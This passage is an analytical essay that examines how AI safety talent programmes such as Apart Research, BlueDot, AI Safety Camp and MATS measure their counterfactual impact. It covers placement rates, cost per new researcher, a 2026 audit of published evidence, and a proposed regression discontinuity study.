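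The 29% is the least reliable of the four, since a placement need not involve a fellow. Sami Jawhar joined METR, which measures what AI models can do, largely because of a hackathon project, and contributed to research in Apart's lab shortly after the hackathon. The 30 placements amount to 0.6% of all hackathon participants. Apart would reply that it designed the funnel to have "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and to concentrate its support on the best people. That's a fair defence of a low percentage, but repeatedly selecting people for the quality of their research also strengthens the selection effect.

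### An impact report with a deadline

When Apart published its impact report in 2025, its funding was due to end in June, and it was asking for $954,800 to cover a year with eight full-time staff. Its appeal on Manifund linked to the report, repeated its main totals and listed what donations of different sizes would fund. For example, $5,000 would support a fellow "producing publication-quality research", and $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers.

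Those two prices are consistent only if each paper takes about five fellows, which matches the totals. A donor who read only the first might think that $5,000 pays for a paper. The appeal also set a goal of 10 to 15 papers for the year, so if the whole budget went on papers, each would cost $64,000 to $95,000. The budget also covered hackathons and training, and the appeal's lower price per paper probably assigns much of the shared cost to those activities.

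The price list gives no cost per placement. Apart had made 26 placements in two and a half years, or about ten a year. At that rate, a year on the full budget would cost roughly $92,000 per placement, counting any that would have happened without Apart. More money might have raised the rate.

In a long reply to a donor, Apart Research wrote that it had been surprised by how important anecdotes were to donors and had given them too little space in its applications. Its November appeal includes many. In one, Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that Apart's fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". This is more useful than ordinary praise because it credits the fellowship with a limited gain rather than his whole career. But the spreadsheet Apart links to contains its "best case studies", so it can't be used to estimate an average effect.

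Most of Apart's self-criticism is in the same reply, and nearly all of it concerns fundraising. Apart thought it should have followed its funders' finances more closely, been more cautious about growing on the assumption that grants would keep rising, and spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London. It concluded that it had acted as well as it could. It did not list any hackathons that taught people little or fellowship projects that produced no useful results.

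Apart said a little more in its application to Manifund, which asks applicants how their project might fail. It listed insufficient funding first, but also mentioned that its hackathons might produce fewer new ideas over time and that its research might fall behind the field's priorities. It followed each risk with reasons not to worry much.

In November, Apart admitted that it had tracked only limited data on people at local hackathon sites, and presented this as a reason to expect more career changes than it had counted. That may be right, but many of the people it didn't track could just as well have done nothing further in AI safety. Better tracking will also depend on people answering surveys. In Bogotá, 16 of the 33 attendees answered Apart's main survey after the event, and nine answered a shorter one about the site. By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the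 number it had budgeted for.

### BlueDot's 123 and 20

In 2024 BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, published a study of people who had taken its alignment course in 2022. It found that 123 graduates, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 123 would not have been doing this work without the course.

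The percentage implies about 332 graduates, which gives

in safety work at the time of the study: 123 ÷ 332 ≈ 37%

increase since the start: (123 − 18) ÷ 332 ≈ 32%

there because of the course: 20 ÷ 332 ≈ 6%

All three figures describe the same people, and a programme could truthfully report any of them as its main result. The 32% has the same weakness as ARENA's confidence ratings, because it compares people only with their earlier selves. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and interest in AI safety grew quickly during the study period. Many people who chose to spend weeks studying alignment would have looked for jobs in the field anyway.

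Counting jobs can't show what people would have done without the course, so the figure of 20 depends on judgement and could easily be wrong. But even if BlueDot missed half of the real cases and the true number is 40, the share is only 12%, a third of the gross figure. Six per cent isn't necessarily a poor result, since 20 additional careers could be excellent value for an online course, depending on what it cost. The estimate also leaves out anyone who would have entered the field anyway but did so a year sooner because of the course.

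BlueDot has since claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 37%, because six months is a much shorter period and "impactful" is a looser standard than roughly full-time safety work. As worded, the 25% also includes people who would have found such roles anyway. In the 2022 cohort, the 20 counterfactual careers were about 19% of the increase of 105. If the same proportion applied here, the course would be responsible for new roles for about 5% of graduates. The proportion could well be lower, because people who find a job that fast were often close to one when they enrolled, as the six job-holders in ARENA 8.0 were.

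Gross counts cause another problem when a funder compares several programmes, because the same people are often counted by more than one. Apart lists MATS and ARENA among the places its participants have gone on to, and eight of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships. The MATS research manager who criticised ARENA had taken part in five programmes, including ARENA and BlueDot. All five could truthfully report an alumnus working in AI safety, so a funder who added up their placements would count this person five times.

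## Outside checks: the AI Safety Camp assessment and the 2026 audit

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams, which work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research to assess the camp's impact, and Arb focused on how many participants became AI safety researchers but would not have without the camp. In the assessment, published in January 2024, Holton and Yagudin estimated that this was true of 5–10% of participants, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

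### Tracing 101 participants

Holton and Yagudin surveyed people from every camp and received 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme, good or bad, are the most likely to answer a survey about it, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

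To avoid depending on replies, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were long enough ago for later work to have appeared, and all three took place online, which made them easier to compare. The estimate came in two steps:

published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before: 21 of 101 (20.8%)

of these, plausibly diverted into AI safety: 8 of 101 (7.9%)

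In the first step, Arb ignored papers that came out of the camp project itself. In the second, it removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published anyway. Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading into the field already and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

Eight could still be too many, because some of them might have entered the field without the camp. As Holton and Yagudin point out, anyone who applies to an AI safety camp is already interested in AI safety. Eight could also be too few, because the second step excludes any experienced AI researcher whom the camp turned towards safety. Holton gave a 70% probability that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. With 8 cases in 101, chance variation alone gives a 70% range of about 5% to 11%, so Holton's range leaves almost no room for mistakes in identifying the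 eight.

The rate may also have changed since those camps. Newcomers now have many more programmes to choose from, so fewer of them may depend on this one.

### The cost of a new researcher

The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and divided the budget by the number of new researchers.

| Yearly budget | If 10 of 100 become researchers | If 5 of 100 do |
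|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The summary's range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle results. The calculation assumes that the cheap camp has as many participants and as high a success rate as one that costs five times as much, which seems unlikely. At the survey's minimum rate of 1.6%, each new researcher would cost between $37,000 and $187,000.

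For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund pays about $53,000 a year for someone to build skills in AI safety. Even if every grant produced a new researcher, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher. But the camp reaches people earlier, and some of its new researchers may need a grant next. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course cost £440 per student for 342 students, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 careers that BlueDot credited to it. That looks cheaper than the camp, but BlueDot counted people in roughly full-time work, while Arb counted people with at least one publication.

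Arb did not try to judge the quality of the research, so none of these figures covers it. In a later comment, Holton assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of quality-adjusted work. At $30,000 per researcher, that gives 333 years per $1 million, which Holton found similar to an estimate for a course run by the Center for AI Safety. The similarity is weak support because the ten years are a guess, and assuming five would halve the result.

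Arb disclosed a conflict of interest in a note added to the assessment. Its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Leech also appears in the results as a typical example of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. There were four or five of them (the assessment gives both numbers), so a director of the evaluating firm gave at least a fifth of the most favourable answers. The career tracking is less vulnerable to this conflict because other people could repeat it from public records. One organiser advised readers to take the whole report "with a grain of salt".

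### The audit's findings

The 2026 audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work* examined what 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, Apart Research, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, had published about their own impact. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, carried out the audit. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for figures, then checked every figure against the live page.

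| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Methodological caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

According to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have what they need for a comparison group. Choosing outcome measures in advance takes almost no effort and would stop a programme from looking at its results and then picking the definition of "working in AI safety" that gives the highest percentage.

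The table covers only what programmes publish, so it excludes ARENA's unreleased comparison with rejected applicants. AI Safety Camp's figure of 8 of 101 came from Arb's reading of participants' careers, so Thomas-Walters goes too far in writing in the audit that every programme that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own reports.

The audit also criticises where programmes publish their best numbers. LASR Labs, a research programme, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni are in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, reports its figure of 70% only in a donation appeal. Neither has published a retrospective. Talos gives the count behind its percentage (58 of 83), which makes it much easier to check than LASR's.

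Thomas-Walters argues that rigour falls as funding rises. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, published an outside assessment in full, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and doesn't define the "impactful roles" in its 25% figure. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programmes had less reason to. This explains the pattern more than it refutes it. Kidd's stronger objection is that MATS has the most money of these programmes and shares a lot of data, and the audit describes MATS as one of the most transparent. The camp and BlueDot do differ, but that doesn't establish a trend across 17 programmes.

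### Two of the audit's examples

The audit's example of a large grant made on thin evidence is the $50 million given to Kairos, which Thomas-Walters links to a retrospective of around 80 people. Kairos (2026) explains the figure of 80 differently in its announcement. It went through the records of all its past programmes, had an AI agent search for people now in full-time AI safety jobs, checked each one by hand and found about 80. So 80 is the number of successes, and Kairos doesn't say how many participants the search covered. It also doesn't say that Coefficient Giving, which made the grant, relied on the count.

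If Kairos placed another 80 people during the two-year grant, each placement would cost $625,000, so the funder presumably expects much faster growth or other benefits, such as Kairos's planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos believes its programmes were mainly responsible for a large fraction of the 80 careers, partly because many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety programme. That is some evidence, but there is no comparison group, so the audit's wider criticism still applies.

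The second example is a dataset of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, which Christopher Clay compiled for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*. Clay called counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and asked for help finding out how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. According to the audit, Clay made this request in January 2024 and nobody seems to have taken it up. The date must be wrong, because MATS had admitted only about 220 people by then, while Clay found 218 MATS profiles and thought the dataset covered a third to a half of all alumni. A reader compared the 218 with the 446 alumni that MATS now claims, so the request more likely dates from early 2026, and the question has been open for months rather than years.

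Clay's preliminary finding was that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of such work and "was eyeballing it a bit". The profiles also came only from people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Still, the average fellowship's rate matched MATS's own figure. If very different programmes all report about 80%, the percentage may depend more on who applies, or on who is easy to find, than on what they teach. More than a fifth of the alumni (139) had done at least one other fellowship, so double counting of placements could be substantial.

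### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes using a regression discontinuity design to separate the programme's effect from selection. Researchers have already used this method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very alike, but only those with 71 got in. Comparing them is fairer than comparing all the fellows with all the rejected applicants, because the fellows were already stronger when they applied.

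The evaluator plots an outcome against the application score and fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it. Both lines may slope upwards, since better applicants tend to do better anyway. The effect is the gap between the lines at the cutoff:

effect = expected outcome at a score of 70 with a place − expected outcome at 70 without one

Thomas-Walters suggests that the main outcome should be whether an applicant is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. An evaluator can usually find this on LinkedIn, so the study wouldn't depend on who answers a survey. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

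The method works best when scores near the cutoff are close to arbitrary, and there is some evidence that they are. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later reassessed them. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the researcher had initially rated one of the two eventual stars below average. An unsigned working analysis from MATS (2026) adds to this evidence, finding that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. However, mentors rated only people who were admitted, and applications might predict more across the whole pool.

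A bigger obstacle is the size of the cohorts. Suppose 60% of the people just above the cutoff get AI safety jobs, against 40% of those just below. With 15 people on each side, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 15 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.18

The difference of 0.20 is then only about 1.1 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they rule out chance. With 150 people on each side, the standard error falls to 0.057 and the same difference is about 3.5 standard errors. Fitting the two lines requires even more people than this simple comparison. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, which would give a better estimate for the field but a worse one for any single programme.

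MATS may be large enough to begin such a study alone. The audit puts its cohorts at 60, but for summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put some 63 people on a waiting list. If those 63 were compared with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, a 20-point difference would be about 2.3 standard errors. However, MATS has no single cutoff, because each research stream ranks its own applicants. The evaluator would also have to allow for people who were later admitted from the waiting list, and for rejected applicants who joined another fellowship, since including the latter would make the study partly a comparison between MATS and other fellowships.

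### Kidd's objections and other replies

Kidd argued that MATS exists mainly to speed people into AI safety careers, and only secondarily to get them jobs they would never otherwise have had. Thomas-Walters replied that the same design could easily be used to study speed, since the time to a first job in the field can be observed for both fellows and rejected applicants. Checking more than once would also help. If fellows were ahead of rejected applicants after 18 months but level with them after four years, the programme would have brought careers forward without adding any.

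Kidd also said that the volunteer mentors choose the fellows and won't accept weaker ones for the sake of an experiment. Kidd thought every cohort matters because AI may match human abilities within only a few years. This is a serious objection to the randomised trial another commenter had suggested, which would allocate places by lottery among the best applicants. It doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses admission decisions that mentors have already made.

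The same answer largely deals with Kidd's complaint that the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. The MATS working analysis uses application data from five cohorts. At two cohorts a year, the earliest cohort dates from 2024, so an evaluator could look up those applicants' careers now.

Kidd then said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but never published them. Kidd suspected that the funder might judge a programme better than outside evaluators could, because evaluation requires a detailed understanding of AI safety research. Other commenters replied that finding the best available grant, as a funder does, is a different task from measuring what a programme caused, and that nobody can check an unpublished study. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. Because these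 studies exist, the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to how much the funder knew, but applicants, smaller donors and other programmes can't use them.

Several people suspected that a few alumni account for most of a programme's value, as a reader had suggested about MATS in 2023. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good's bootcamps guessed that the best three of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would provide little evidence about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation, where meeting the right mentor or co-founder could matter a lot. The design is therefore more useful for deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 than whether it should exist.

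Another commenter pointed out that selection alone helps employers, because a fellowship that has already picked out good candidates saves them time. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. But if selection were a programme's only benefit, the programme could drop the teaching and publish a list of the people it chose.

The bluntest reply was that the programmes obviously work and should spend the money on improving their courses instead. The experience of Leaf, a related programme, suggests otherwise. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes disappointing results from a follow-up study of Leaf's 2023 residential fellowship. Those results led Leaf to give residential programmes a lower priority and turn to online ones.

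### Whether someone else would have filled the job

A fellow who got a job because of a programme may still have displaced an equally good runner-up, as Ines may have done in the invented example. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on whether this happens. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a note from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

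Regression discontinuity can't settle this question, and its results can mislead when applicants compete for the same jobs. If 15 fellows and 15 people who narrowly missed a place compete for 15 vacancies, and nine fellows and six of the others are hired, the hiring rates are 60% and 40%. If employers would have filled all 15 vacancies from the same 30 people without the fellowship, the study would show a 20-point effect even though the field gained no extra workers.

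How often this happens depends on whether employers are short of good candidates. One estimate in the audit is that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Kairos likewise thinks that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. If they are right, junior researchers are the hires most likely to displace someone similar. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. This short survey would provide evidence that no programme can get from its own alumni.

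### ML4Good publishes its assessment

ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. The audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment that it had used in a funding application but never made public.

ML4Good says the assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't answer, a full cost per outcome, and caveats beside the headline figure. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the cohorts began but before it surveyed alumni. It has not followed up with rejected applicants but aims to do so for its next cohort.

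ML4Good had therefore already done much of what the audit found missing elsewhere, but had shown it only to a funder. ARENA's figures on rejected applicants and Coefficient Giving's studies of MATS are also unpublished. Some of the gaps in the audit's table may exist only because work has not been published, and programmes could publish it far more quickly than they could run a new study.
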